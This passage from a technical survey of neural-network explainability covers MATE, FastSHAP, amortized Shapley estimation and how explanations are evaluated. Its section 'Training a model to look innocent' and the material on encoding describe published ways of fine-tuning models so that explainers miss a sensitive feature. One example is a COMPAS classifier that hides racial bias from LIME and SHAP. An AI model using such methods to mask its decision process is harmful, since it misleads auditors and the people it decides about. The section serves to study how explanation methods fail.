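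The gains are hard to attribute to meta-learning in particular. In the published algorithm, MetaGMT computes the edge scores once, before it copies the classifier, and the sparsity term depends only on those scores. As written, then, the term has no gradient with respect to the copy's parameters, and the inner loop changes nothing. The code may well recompute the scores from the classifier's internal representations at each step, in which case the inner loop would have an effect. If it doesn't, MetaGMT is GMT trained without the sparsity term, and the improvement would come from dropping that term. Bhattacharya and colleagues compare MetaGMT with GMT trained on its usual loss. Telling the two explanations apart would require a run with the inner loop switched off.

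## Whether a lower explanation loss means a truer explanation

The case for MATE rests on a short inference, and other work on training models to be explainable often relies on something similar:

1. GNNExplainer's loss is low when the masked graph still yields the model's prediction.
2. Training with the explainer in the loop lowers this loss.
3. Explanations of the trained model are therefore more faithful.

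The first step is true by construction. The second has some support. Spinelli and colleagues plotted the loss on BA-shapes and Tree-grids, and on both datasets it started lower after MATE. But the conclusion also requires that whatever is enough to preserve a prediction is what produced it, and this can fail even for a simple model. Suppose a model approves a loan if the applicant has a guarantor or a large deposit, and one applicant has both. Keeping only the guarantor preserves the approval, so a mask that shows just this feature has a low loss. The applicant would conclude that the loan depends on the guarantor, although the model would approve it without one.

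### A lower loss and a worse score

Spinelli and colleagues believe the explanations improved because the loss was lower, but one of their two plots counts against this. With MATE, GNNExplainer's AUC rose on BA-shapes but fell from 0.668 to 0.628 on Tree-grids. Rerunning the explainer with new random seeds changed the scores by only about 0.002, so chance in the explainer can't account for the fall, though chance in training the network might. PGExplainer and SubgraphX did better on the same MATE-trained model, PGExplainer by a wide margin, so the only explainer that got worse was GNNExplainer, whose loss MATE had used.

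The AUC can't show that GNNExplainer's explanations became less faithful on Tree-grids either. The planted pattern is a three-by-three grid with 12 edges. Suppose the network relies on only four of them, and an explainer gives those four a score of 1 and every other edge a score of 0. This explanation is perfect, but its AUC is only (4 + 4)/12, or 0.667, because the four edges rank above every edge outside the grid, while the other eight grid edges tie with those outside and count half. If training then leads the network to rely on three edges, an equally perfect explanation has an AUC of (3 + 4.5)/12, or 0.625.

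These invented figures happen to be close to the real ones. They show that a drop of four points is compatible with MATE having completely succeeded in making the network rely on fewer edges, though they don't show that it did. The drop is just as compatible with failure, since the network may still use most of the grid while GNNExplainer now selects a few edges that happen to preserve the prediction. PGExplainer's high score doesn't settle which of these happened, because an explainer that highlighted all 12 edges would score 1 whether or not the network used them.

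### What agreement with a planted motif measures

Dataset designers make a planted motif, such as the grid, determine the labels, but a network trained on those labels may not use the motif. Faber and colleagues raised this objection in 2021 in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) also found common pitfalls in how researchers generate the synthetic data for such tests and in the metrics they apply.

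*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarizes one of their arguments, which concerns bias terms, the constants that a network adds to its outputs whatever the input. BA-2motifs, where each graph contains either a house or a ring, can illustrate this. Suppose that a network gives "house" a constant score of 4, and gives "ring" a score of 8 if it detects a ring and 0 otherwise. It classifies every graph correctly without detecting houses. For a graph with a house, it gives the right class a probability of 0.98, and would still do so if we deleted every edge. The empty mask therefore has the lowest explanation loss. An explainer that returned this mask would be right about the network, while one that highlighted the house would get a perfect AUC even though the network ignores the house.

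The score can also be too high. A trivial rule, such as picking a node's nearest neighbours, may recover the motif without reflecting the network's computation. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adds that on some benchmarks even a random node or edge suffices. If the network performs poorly, a low score may be due to poor training rather than a bad explainer. Faber and colleagues designed three synthetic benchmarks to avoid these problems.

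A network may also use only part of a motif if that part is enough to distinguish the classes. Larger motifs probably offer more such shortcuts. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* reports that leading explainers fail on graphs with large ground-truth explanations, and the nine-node grid is the largest motif in MATE's synthetic tests.

The motif is still relevant. In MATE's synthetic datasets, only the shape of the graph is informative, so a network that classifies nearly every node correctly is probably using some of the motif. There is also evidence that agreement with the motif tracks more direct tests. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) scores explanations by whether removing them changes the prediction and whether keeping only them preserves it. On BA-shapes, Tree-cycles and a version of MUTAG, the explainers that did well on these tests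 also tended to match the planted motif well.

That is a good reason to use motifs to rank explainers on one network. But MATE's results require comparing two networks that may have learned different rules. If training changed which edges the network uses, the correct explanation changed too, but explanations are still scored against the same motifs.

### Fewer features or familiarity with masks

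A lower explanation loss after training could mean that the network now depends on fewer edges, so a small mask captures most of what matters. Its explanations would then be truer as well as shorter, though they would describe a somewhat different model. The loss could also fall because the network has learned to handle graphs with missing edges. An ordinary network is rarely trained on such graphs, and its output on them can be erratic. After training on them, it might predict the right class for nearly any thinned graph while processing full graphs exactly as before, and its explanations would be no more informative.

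A comparison with random masks could distinguish between these readings. For each node, one would shuffle the weights of GNNExplainer's mask among the surrounding edges. The shuffled mask has the same total weight and entropy, so both masks incur the same penalties, and any difference in loss comes from the prediction. Many shuffled masks would cut the node off from the edges they keep, so a fairer comparison would use random connected subgraphs grown outward from the node, each as large as the explanation.

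The masks should be small. If a network depends on two edges out of 40, 24% of random masks with 20 edges would keep both, so its loss on random masks would fall even though it had not adapted to them. With six edges, only 1.9% of random masks would keep both.

The table shows a possible result, using invented probabilities for the predicted class. The gap is the loss on random edges minus the loss on the explainer's edges.

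| Network | Explainer's six edges | Six random edges | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| MATE, if only the explainer's edges gain | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| MATE, if both gain equally | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| MATE, if nearly any edges are enough | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

The explainer's loss falls from 0.51 to 0.11 in all three MATE rows. If only the explainer's edges gained, the network would probably have concentrated its prediction on them. If other edges gained equally, the whole improvement would come from the network getting used to masks. If nearly any six edges were enough to reproduce the prediction, the explanations would have become less informative, because the explainer's choice of edges would hardly matter.

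The same idea could be applied during training by running MATE with shuffled masks in its inner loop and leaving everything else unchanged. If explainers then improved as much as they do with fitted masks, the benefit would come from training on thinned graphs, and developers could get it with less computation. Spinelli and colleagues report neither comparison.

Even if there is a wide gap between fitted and random masks, the network might have learned to predict the answer from which edges the explainer selects. Researchers trying to mislead explainers have shown that training can produce this behavior.

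### Training a model to look innocent

Plumb and colleagues distinguish training that improves the quality of explanations, as ExpO does, from training that changes their content. Their example of the second kind is *Right for the Right Reasons*, a method in which a user names features the model should not rely on and training penalizes the model's gradient with respect to them. The hope is that the model stops using these features and that its explanations reflect the change.

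A penalty on the gradient can fall to zero while the model keeps using the feature. Take a feature x that is always 0 or 1, such as sex in many datasets, and the model f(x) = 3x² − 2x³. The output is 0 for one group and 1 for the other, so the feature alone determines the output. The gradient is 6x − 6x², which is zero at both 0 and 1, so a gradient explanation would give the feature a score of zero for every person in the data. IntGrad, which averages the gradient along a path from 0 to 1, would give it a score of 1, so using it as a second explainer would reveal the dependence in this case.

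Checking an explanation with a second explainer does not always show whether it is true. In *You Shouldn't Trust Me* (2020), Dimanov and colleagues fine-tuned trained models with an explanation penalty, which lowered the apparent importance of a sensitive feature under several popular explainers at once, with little change in accuracy. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019), Heo and colleagues added the explanation itself to the loss and fine-tuned image classifiers until heat maps from methods such as Grad-CAM highlighted a location they had chosen. The manipulation also affected explainers they had not trained against. These results weaken one argument for MATE, because improvements in PGExplainer and SubgraphX don't by themselves show that the explanations became truer.

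Heo and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuning had changed how the network makes its predictions, since the new heat maps could then be correct. They removed pixels in order of their supposed importance, recorded how quickly the prediction worsened, and concluded that the network's way of making predictions had largely stayed the same. They also manipulated a network while training it to resist adversarial inputs, and it kept both its accuracy and its resistance.

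*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to mislead both explainers without an explanation term. LIME and KernelSHAP query a model with altered inputs, many of which look unlike real data. The paper's classifier discriminates by race on realistic records but switches to a harmless rule when a detector flags a record as artificial. If LIME draws 1,000 altered records and the detector flags 950, LIME fits its linear model almost entirely to the harmless rule. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, the explanations looked harmless while the decisions about real people stayed biased.

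A defender can make the altered inputs harder to recognize, for instance by filling in absent features with the conditional rule, but this makes estimation harder. *SHLIME* (2025) revisits the COMPAS attack and tests combinations of LIME and SHAP as a defense.

These attacks all required someone who wanted to deceive. MATE and ExpO specify no target explanation, and neither rewards hiding a feature. The attacks prove only that an accurate model can have a good-looking but false explanation. For ExpO there is also some evidence against the worry, because LIME's error fell at the real test inputs and not only at the artificial points around them.

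### A perfect explanation loss with an empty explanation

In graph networks with built-in explanations, the design that MetaGMT uses, an explanation can minimize the loss without being informative. The classifier sees only the part of the graph that the extractor selects, so that part always preserves the prediction. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that it may still reveal nothing about how the network decides.

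In Azzolin and colleagues' simplest example, each graph contains red and blue nodes, and the label depends on whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which carry no information about the label. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then selects the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green one otherwise. The classifier only has to check the selected node's color. The network is always right and each explanation is a single node, but a user would conclude that green and violet matter and would never see red or blue. This fault, in which the choice of features gives away the prediction, is called *encoding*. They prove that five existing designs, including a version of GMT, can reach the lowest possible error with explanations of this kind.

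They then trained networks to do it on purpose, by adding a loss term that pushes the extractor toward nodes of their choosing. They ran each experiment with five random seeds. These are the results for GSAT, one of the designs:

| Dataset | What the explanation showed | Accuracy, ordinary → manipulated (%) | Match with the chosen explanation (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored nodes | The green or violet node | 100.0 → 99.1 | 99.7 |
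| Handwritten digits | Background pixels | 94.7 → 93.8 | 93.6 |
| Film reviews | Punctuation | 84.0 → 82.6 | 97.2 |

Across three designs and four datasets, accuracy never fell by more than two points. The match with the chosen explanation was above 92% in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception was a network called SMGNN, which reached only 59% on film reviews, where the test graphs differ from the training graphs. On validation graphs that resemble the training data, it reached 96.5%.

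Two further results, both from Azzolin and colleagues, bear directly on MATE. They trained networks whose explanations closely matched the human-defined ground truth but left out other attributes the networks relied on. An explanation can therefore agree closely with a planted motif while omitting part of what the network uses. They also found that empty explanations can arise without manipulation, perhaps because encoding the answer helps with the task itself. On the handwritten digits, a network called DIR scored 41.8% with ordinary training, varying widely between seeds, and 94.7% when they trained it to encode its answer in background pixels.

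Faithfulness tests often missed the problem. On the colored nodes, a test that swaps the unselected part of the graph for part of another graph rejected at most 3% of these explanations. A new test by Azzolin and colleagues, which allows all kinds of changes to the unselected part, rejected about half.

### The case for training models to be explained

Despite these failures, *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) argues for making explanations part of training. It notes that researchers keep proposing post-hoc explainers and then debunking them, and that there is no reason to expect such an explainer to work on an ordinary model. An ordinary model was never trained on inputs with missing parts, so when an explainer removes some words or pixels, the change in output may show only how the model reacts to strange inputs.

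On this view, testing an explanation by removing parts of the input is meaningful only if the model is familiar with masked inputs. The 2024 paper describes work that gave language models such as RoBERTa this familiarity by hiding parts of the inputs during training, without changing the models' architecture.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, go further. They work at Guide Labs, which trained the interpretable language model that the paper presents, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They accept that a post-hoc method can succeed on a given model, but argue that nothing guarantees it unless training prepared the model for the method. They define a faithful attribution by two conditions. *Validity* requires that training covered the altered inputs that the attribution relies on. *Agreement* requires the scores to predict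 what an alteration will do:

| actual change in output − change predicted from the scores | ≤ ξ

where ξ is the error that one is willing to tolerate.

The model Steerling-8B learns by restoring masked words. Training masks words at random and varies the share masked from none to all, so inputs with missing words resemble the model's training data. MATE meets the validity condition only in part, because nearly all the masks used to train its network come from GNNExplainer. A network could also meet the condition fully just by being trained on masked inputs, without its explanations matching its behavior any better.

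Training can make explanations truer by improving agreement, as the two-feature game from the start shows. The output was 4 with feature 1 alone, 2 with feature 2 alone and 10 with both. With both present, removing feature 1 lowers the output by 8, removing feature 2 lowers it by 6, and removing both lowers it by 10. No pair of scores can predict all three changes, since 8 and 6 add up to 14, not 10. The best scores, 6.67 and 4.67, are off by 1.33 for each change. This error comes entirely from the 4 points that arise only when the features are combined. If training reduced those 4 points to 1, the best scores would be off by 0.33.

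ExpO's penalty roughly measures how badly an explanation predicts the effects of changes to the input, so a lower value does mean a truer explanation, at least for the kind of changes it samples. Plumb and colleagues tested their explanations on random changes with a standard deviation of 0.1, where each feature's own standard deviation is 1, so their results support claims about small changes only. GNNExplainer's loss instead measures whether one masked graph yields the same class, so it can fall without the explanation getting any better at predicting what other changes would do.

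People can misread an explanation even when there is agreement. Steerling-8B also attributes its outputs to named concepts, and Madsen and colleagues describe how a concept labelled "sports" might carry hidden information about gender. The concept's score would correctly predict the effect of turning it down, so the attribution would pass both conditions, but a user would believe that the output depended on sports alone. They therefore separately require that each label accurately describe what its variable encodes.

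## Training an explainer network on precomputed explanations

If a model is finished, the simplest way to get fast explanations is to treat explaining as an ordinary prediction task. A developer runs a slow explainer on a few thousand inputs, stores the results, and trains an explainer network e to reproduce them by minimizing

(1/N) Σ ‖e(xᵢ) − a(xᵢ)‖²

Here a(xᵢ) is the stored explanation of input xᵢ, which serves as its label, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared differences over all feature scores.

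The network learns about the explained model only from these labels, so the developer must decide which slow explainer to copy, how many model runs to use for each label, how many inputs to label, and whether the network should start from the explained model's weights.

### Which explainer to copy

A network that reproduces its labels perfectly is only as faithful as the explainer that produced them. *CXPlain* (Schwab and Karlen, 2019) computes its labels by removing one feature at a time, recording how much the explained model's error rises, and dividing each rise by the total. Suppose a model's error is 0.1 with all three features present, and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 when the first, second and third are removed in turn. The rises are 0.6, 0.2 and 0, so the scores are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. With p features, a label takes only p + 1 model runs. Because the scores are shares of a total, *CXPlain* trains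 its network with the KL divergence, which compares two distributions, instead of squared error.

These labels fail when features can substitute for each other. In the earlier example of an applicant with both a guarantor and a large deposit, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both would score zero, whereas the Shapley value would split the credit. The labels also measure a feature's contribution to the model's accuracy, which is not quite the same as its contribution to the output. Schwab and Karlen report that CXPlain was significantly more accurate than other explainers that need only the model's outputs. But they measured accuracy by masking the top-ranked pixels and recording how far the prediction moved, which resembles how they made the labels.

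Two papers from 2021 describe networks trained to imitate explainers that need more computation. In *Efficient Explanations from Empirical Explainers*, the network is similar in size to the text classifier being explained and predicts the IntGrad score of each word in the classifier's input. In *Learning to Explain*, Situ, Zukerman and colleagues collect explanations from existing methods and train a network on them. They wanted to save computation, but they also hoped to make explanations more consistent, because they say slow explainers often give very different explanations for similar inputs.

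### How much sampled explanations vary

A slow explainer can even give different explanations of the same input from one run to the next. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) explained the predictions of two classifiers based on BERT, a widely used language model. One judges whether a Yelp review is positive, and the other, trained on the MNLI dataset, judges whether one sentence follows from another. They explained 500 inputs from each dataset five times, changing only the random seed, and compared the resulting word rankings.

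| Method | Yelp: rank correlation | Yelp: shared words in top 5 | Yelp: seconds per input | MNLI: rank correlation | MNLI: shared words in top 5 | MNLI: seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 | 0.16 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.5 | 33 | 0.52 | 3.2 | 20 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.7 | 123 | 0.76 | 4.1 | 89 |
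| 25 random orderings | 0.84 | 3.4 | 184 | 0.75 | 3.5 | 128 |

The method in the last row estimates Shapley values by adding the words one at a time in 25 random orders instead of every possible order. A review of 150 words would take about 3,750 model runs.

Two runs of KernelSHAP on the same review share about one of their top five words when each uses 200 samples, a common setting. The runs agree even less on longer texts. LIME has a similar weakness. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) found that with fewer than 4,000 samples per film review, slightly changing the number of samples produced very different explanations.

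### A BERT explainer for text

Yang and colleagues chose the 25-ordering method for their labels because they considered it the most stable. On Yelp it had the highest rank correlation, but on MNLI KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples was at least as stable and took less time. They computed labels for 25,000 Yelp reviews and took 9,815 existing ones for MNLI, using 80% of each set for training. The explainer network is a pretrained BERT with an added linear layer that turns its representation of each word into a score. It does not start from the explained model's weights or receive that model's predicted class as input.

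The network explains an input in less than 50 milliseconds, 40 to 60 times faster than KernelSHAP with 200 samples. To measure its accuracy, Yang and colleagues compared its word rankings on unseen texts with those of the 25-ordering method:

| Rank correlation with 25 orderings | MNLI | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
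| 2 orderings | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| 3 orderings | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 5 orderings | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Explainer network | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Explainer network plus 5 orderings | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Another run of 25 orderings | 0.75 | 0.84 |

The network is about as accurate as using two orderings on MNLI and three on Yelp, where three would take roughly 22 seconds. Yang and colleagues write that the network does worse than KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples, but its correlation is higher on Yelp.

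They also tested faithfulness directly by masking the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of words and measuring how far the classifier's accuracy fell. The network was more faithful by this test than KernelSHAP with 200 samples, but less faithful than KernelSHAP with 2,000 or 8,000 samples or the 25 orderings. It did worse than KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples despite its higher correlation on Yelp, possibly because the correlation counts all words equally, whereas the test depends on the few with the highest scores.

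When more time is available, the network's scores can serve as a starting point. Yang and colleagues add the contributions from a few random orderings to these scores, effectively treating the network's output as one more ordering. This helps most when there are few orderings. With five, the result is only 0.02 better than using the five orderings alone.

A trained network always gives the same explanation for the same input, which Yang and colleagues count as an advantage. But the explanation still depends on randomness in training, which a user who sees only one network would not notice. When they retrained the network on the same labels with new seeds, the rankings from different runs had a correlation of 0.77 on MNLI and 0.76 on Yelp. When each run used a random tenth of the labels, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.40.

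Generating the labels takes the most compute. At 184 seconds each, 25,000 labels would take about 1,280 hours on one GPU. Yang and colleagues found that about 5,000 were enough for good performance on Yelp, but generating that many would still take about 255 hours.

### Why noisy labels can be enough

*Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) shows that a network can be much more accurate than the labels it is trained on, provided that the labels are right on average. Spending three minutes on each label may therefore be unnecessary.

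The two-feature game from the start illustrates this. Feature 1 adds 4 in one order and 8 in the other, so its Shapley value is 6. A label based on a single random order is therefore 4 or 8 with equal probability, and always wrong by 2. If the network outputs a, its expected squared error against such labels is

½(a − 4)² + ½(a − 8)² = (a − 6)² + 4

The 4 at the end is the variance of the noisy labels. It adds the same amount to the loss whatever output a the network gives, so the best output is still 6, even though no label equals 6.

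In practice, each input usually has only one label, so the network has to average labels across inputs it treats as similar. With 100 inputs like this one, the average label would typically be within about 0.2 of the true value. The method thus relies on similar inputs having similar explanations. It also fails if the network memorizes the noise in individual labels. To guard against this, Covert and colleagues choose the version of the network that best predicts a separate set of equally noisy labels. The noise in those labels raises every version's loss by about the same amount, so it doesn't bias the choice.

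The constant also helps interpret published results. Yang and colleagues report that two runs of 25 orderings on a Yelp review differ by a mean squared error of 0.0066. Half of that, 0.0033, is the variance of one label, so no network can predict new labels with a lower expected error. Yet they report an error of 0.0000045 for their network. They probably computed this figure on a different scale, so their rank correlations are better evidence. Those correlations probably understate how close the network is to the exact Shapley values, because the labels used for comparison are also noisy.

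### What noise and bias cost

Noise does slow training down. For the simple case of a linear explainer trained by gradient descent, Covert and colleagues prove an upper limit on the remaining error after T steps. The limit is proportional to

(label variance + a constant) / (T + 1)

When the variance is large, doubling it requires about twice as many steps for the same guarantee. Halving the number of model runs per label roughly doubles the variance, so the total number of runs stays about the same if every step uses a new label. The runs then cover twice as many inputs, which should help the network generalize. For example, Yang and colleagues could have labeled 125,000 reviews with one ordering each, using as many model runs as 5,000 reviews with 25 orderings each. They did not try this, and Covert and colleagues leave the best balance between the number and quality of labels to future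 research.

Bias is different, because no amount of training removes it. Suppose a second labeling method always gives feature 1 a score of 5:

| Labels for feature 1 (true value 6) | Squared error of a label | What the network learns | Squared error of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 8, equally often | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Always 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The second method's labels are individually better, but an explainer trained on them is worse. The training loss also falls to zero, so the developer would see no sign of the error.

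Covert and colleagues observed something similar in practice when they compared three Shapley estimators. SGD-Shapley, which is known to be biased, often had the lowest squared error of the three, yet networks trained on its labels were less accurate than the labels themselves. KernelSHAP is also biased, but its bias shrinks as the number of samples grows, and it caused no visible problems even with 512 samples.

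Squared error also gives too much weight to images with large scores, as Covert and colleagues found when they trained a network to copy LIME and Banzhaf values (a relative of Shapley values that weights all subsets equally). Both methods give tiny scores to most images and large scores to a few. An error of 10% on a score of 10 adds as much to the loss as outputting 0 where the true score is 1, so training mostly reduced the error on the few images with large scores. The network had a lower squared error than the labels, but it ranked the features within an image less accurately than the labels did. Rescaling every label to the same overall size improved the rankings modestly, and for LIME only when the labels were noisy.

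### Many images, few samples

In their main experiment, Covert and colleagues used 9,469 photographs, each divided into 196 patches, and labeled each photograph with KernelSHAP. Their explainer started from the weights of the image classifier it was to explain, with a few new layers at the end. To get reference explanations, they ran KernelSHAP with a million samples on 100 images.

The network trained on labels from only 512 samples was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 20,000 samples, roughly 40 times as many. It also worked well on images outside the training set. Training it for 50 passes through the data added little computation, equivalent to 183 more KernelSHAP samples per image. In a comparison with equal computation, KernelSHAP used 2,440 samples per image, while the network's labels used 2,257 and its training used the rest. In this comparison, the network was more accurate than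 KernelSHAP with as few as 250 images, and its advantage grew with dataset size. FastSHAP, which trains without labels, reached similar accuracy with the same amount of computation.

Each result comes from a single training run, because Covert and colleagues considered repeated runs too expensive. They measured how closely the network's output matched the reference explanations, but not how well the reference explanations describe the classifier. They had fine-tuned the classifier on randomly masked images so that it could handle missing patches. This step is impossible when the model may not be changed, and the labels would then have to be based on its outputs for unfamiliar inputs. This applies to Yang and colleagues, who used downloaded classifiers and replaced missing words with padding symbols.

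Starting from the explained model's weights requires access to them, which a vendor's customer may not have. Covert and colleagues found that starting from pretrained weights made training faster and more stable, but they did not compare starting from the classifier's weights with starting from a general-purpose model's weights. The BERT explainer shows that starting from a general-purpose model can work.

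### Scores for training examples

The argument about noisy labels applies to any quantity that an estimator gets right on average. Covert and colleagues use it for *data valuation*, which scores each training example by how much it contributes to a model's accuracy. Data Shapley, a standard method, treats examples as players in a game. For each of many random subsets of the data, it trains one model with a given example and one without it, then records how much the example changes accuracy.

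On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small images, estimates from five samples per image had a correlation of 0.58 with near-exact values. A network trained on those estimates reached 0.81. The benefit was slight with 250 examples in two smaller tabular datasets.

The network was also better at finding mislabeled images than direct estimates from 100 samples. When Covert and colleagues mislabeled 10% of the images, the network ranked a mislabeled image below a correctly labeled one 98% of the time, compared with 94% for the direct estimates. Accuracy alone is unlikely to explain this, because the direct estimates should have a correlation of about 0.95 with the exact values if their error shrinks with the number of samples in the usual way, and the network's correlation was 0.81. Covert and colleagues suspect that the network benefited from seeing the raw images, while the models used to compute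 its training targets used features from another network. It may have learned a score that is more useful for cleaning data than the one it was trained to copy, but that is not evidence of faithfulness.

*Data attribution* is the narrower task of estimating how much a training example affected one particular prediction. The datamodels method does this by training many models on random subsets of the data and fitting a linear regression to their outputs. Covert and colleagues prove that, in a slightly modified version, an example's score equals the average difference that including it makes to the prediction. A few random subsets therefore give a noisy but unbiased label. A network that takes both the training example and the new input could learn from such labels, though Covert and colleagues have not tested this.

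### Single-sample targets in reinforcement learning

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) uses noisy targets at an earlier stage of the computation. It attributes the probability that an agent trained by trial and error takes an action to the features of the current state, such as earlier guesses and clues in the code-breaking game Mastermind. Like FastSHAP, its explainer network learns from KernelSHAP's loss and needs no stored explanations, but the loss requires the value function v(S). Under the conditional rule, v(S) is the average probability of the action over all states that match the current one on the features in S.

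They first trained a separate network to predict v(S), but this took about as much computation as the explainer, and the network's errors carried over into the explanations. Their alternative is to draw one state that shares the features in S and use the action's probability in that state as the target. If that probability is 0.9 in half of the matching states and 0.1 in the rest, v(S) is 0.5. Every target is then off by 0.4, but the targets are right on average, so the same explanation minimizes the loss as with exact values of v(S).

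In a version of Mastermind with eight features and 53 states, small enough to compute exact Shapley values, the single-sample targets halved total training time and produced explanations as accurate as those from training on exact values of v(S). Drawing a matching state is easy with 53 states, but Beechey and Şimşek acknowledge that in large or continuous settings the agent's recorded experience covers the possible states only sparsely.

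When the explained model is an agent that is still learning, its behavior changes and stored explanations go out of date. Beechey and Şimşek instead trained the explainer alongside the agent. With one or two explainer updates per agent update, errors rose sharply when the agent improved quickly, but with ten or fifty they stayed fairly low.

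## Training an explainer network on the explanation's own objective

A developer can skip the stored labels altogether. A per-instance explainer such as KernelSHAP already minimizes an explanation loss, and the same loss can train a network. If ℓ(x, a) is the loss of explanation a for input x, the per-instance explainer searches for the best a for one x. An explainer network e instead minimizes the average

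(1/N) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, e(xᵢ))

over the training inputs. Each term depends only on the network's output for that input, so a network that could output anything for any input would reach the lowest average by giving every input its own best explanation. A real network uses the same parameters for all inputs, so it may do worse on some in order to do better on others.

### From KernelSHAP to FastSHAP

Jethani and colleagues derived FastSHAP in this way. For one input x and one class y, KernelSHAP looks for the scores φᵢ that minimize

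Σ w(S) · ( v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ )²

where the inner sum covers the features in S and v(∅) is the output with no features present. The scores must also add up to v(all) − v(∅). FastSHAP replaces the free scores with the output of a network with parameters θ. It also draws subsets at random, with probability proportional to w(S), so the weights no longer appear in the formula:

L(θ) = average over x, y and S of ( v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ(x, y; θ) )²

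The basic training loop repeats five steps:

1. Draw an input x from the training data, a class y and a subset S.
2. Run the explainer network on x to get a score for every feature.
3. Correct the scores so that they add up to v(all) − v(∅).
4. Compute v(S) and compare it with v(∅) plus the scores of the features in S.
5. Change θ by one gradient step that reduces the squared difference.

Consider again the game in which the output is 0 with no features, 4 with feature 1, 2 with feature 2 and 10 with both. The loop draws each single feature half of the time and never draws the pair, because subsets in the loss are neither empty nor full. Without the constraint on the sum, the network would minimize

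½(4 − φ₁)² + ½(2 − φ₂)²

and output (4, 2), which leaves out the 4 points that arise only when the features are combined. With the constraint, φ₂ = 10 − φ₁, and the loss becomes

½(φ₁ − 4)² + ½(φ₁ − 8)²

This is the same loss as training a network on labels that each come from one random order, so the best output is now (6, 4), the exact Shapley values. In this small game, FastSHAP amounts to training on noisy labels without storing them. With more features the two methods differ, but both depend on the network averaging noisy targets across similar inputs.

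As with noisy labels, even a perfect explainer has a loss of 4 here, so a developer can't tell from the loss alone how accurate the explanations are. Measuring their accuracy requires comparing them with reference explanations.

### Making the scores add up

The correction in step 3 splits any shortfall or excess evenly among the d features:

φᵢ ← φᵢ + (1/d) · ( v(all) − v(∅) − Σ φⱼ )

Suppose the network predicts (5, 4.4). These scores add up to 9.4, which is 0.6 too low, so each score rises by 0.3 and the result is (5.3, 4.7). The distance to the true (6, 4) falls from 1.08 to 0.99. Jethani and colleagues prove that the correction never increases this distance, but an individual score can still get worse. Here, feature 2's score goes from 0.4 too high to 0.7 too high.

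Correcting the unconstrained answer (4, 2) gives exactly (6, 4). The same holds for any number of features, because the sampling treats all features alike. In theory, then, a developer could train without the correction and apply it only when explaining. In practice it works better in training too, as the average distances from the reference explanations show:

| Use of the correction | Census, 12 features | Bankruptcy, 96 features |
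|---|---|---|
| In training and when explaining | 0.0229 | 0.0295 |
| Only when explaining | 0.0406 | 0.0407 |
| Never | 0.0501 | 0.0408 |

One likely reason is that the network no longer has to learn what the scores should add up to.

Jethani and colleagues also tried a softer method, a penalty that adds γ times the squared gap to the loss. In the two-feature game, γ = 0.1 moves the best output only from (4, 2) to (4.57, 2.57), while γ = 10 moves it to (5.95, 3.95). A very large γ makes gradient descent ineffective. On the census and bankruptcy data, adding the penalty with γ = 0.1 generally made the scores less accurate, so they used only the correction for tabular data. They used neither the correction nor the penalty for images.

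### Less noisy gradients

A single random subset gives a noisy estimate of how to change the network. In the two-feature game, drawing feature 1 pulls feature 1's score towards 4, while drawing feature 2 pulls that same score towards 8. Jethani and colleagues reduce this noise by averaging over batches of inputs, computing the loss for all classes at once, and drawing several subsets per input. They also pair each subset with its complement, the features it leaves out. In the two-feature game, pairing removes the noise entirely, because the two single-feature subsets are always drawn together.

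According to the paper's formula, using m subsets per input divides the variance of the gradient by m. Because the m subsets share one input, this is exact only when the average gradient is the same for every input, as it is once the network is perfect. Early in training, extra subsets should therefore help less than the formula predicts. In the experiments, more subsets generally brought the scores closer to the reference on all four tabular datasets, and pairing improved accuracy further for any number of subsets above one. The final version uses 32 to 64 subsets per input, with pairing.

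### A surrogate for missing features

Computing the loss requires v(S), but most models cannot run on part of an input. By default, FastSHAP trains another network, the *surrogate*, to predict the explained model's output from a masked input, in which a special value replaces each hidden feature. Training minimizes the KL divergence between the explained model's output on the complete input and the surrogate's output on the masked one.

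Many complete inputs look the same once some features are hidden, and the explained model may give each a different output. The surrogate can give only one output for all of them, and the average of the model's outputs has the lowest loss. A perfect surrogate therefore computes v(S) under the conditional rule, with only one run per subset. It learns only from the explained model's outputs, so it works for a finished model that can't be changed.

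The surrogate follows the conditional rule, so a feature can get credit even if the explained model never uses it, as income would in the loan model that decides only by postcode. Jethani and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations reflect the information a feature carries rather than how the model uses it.

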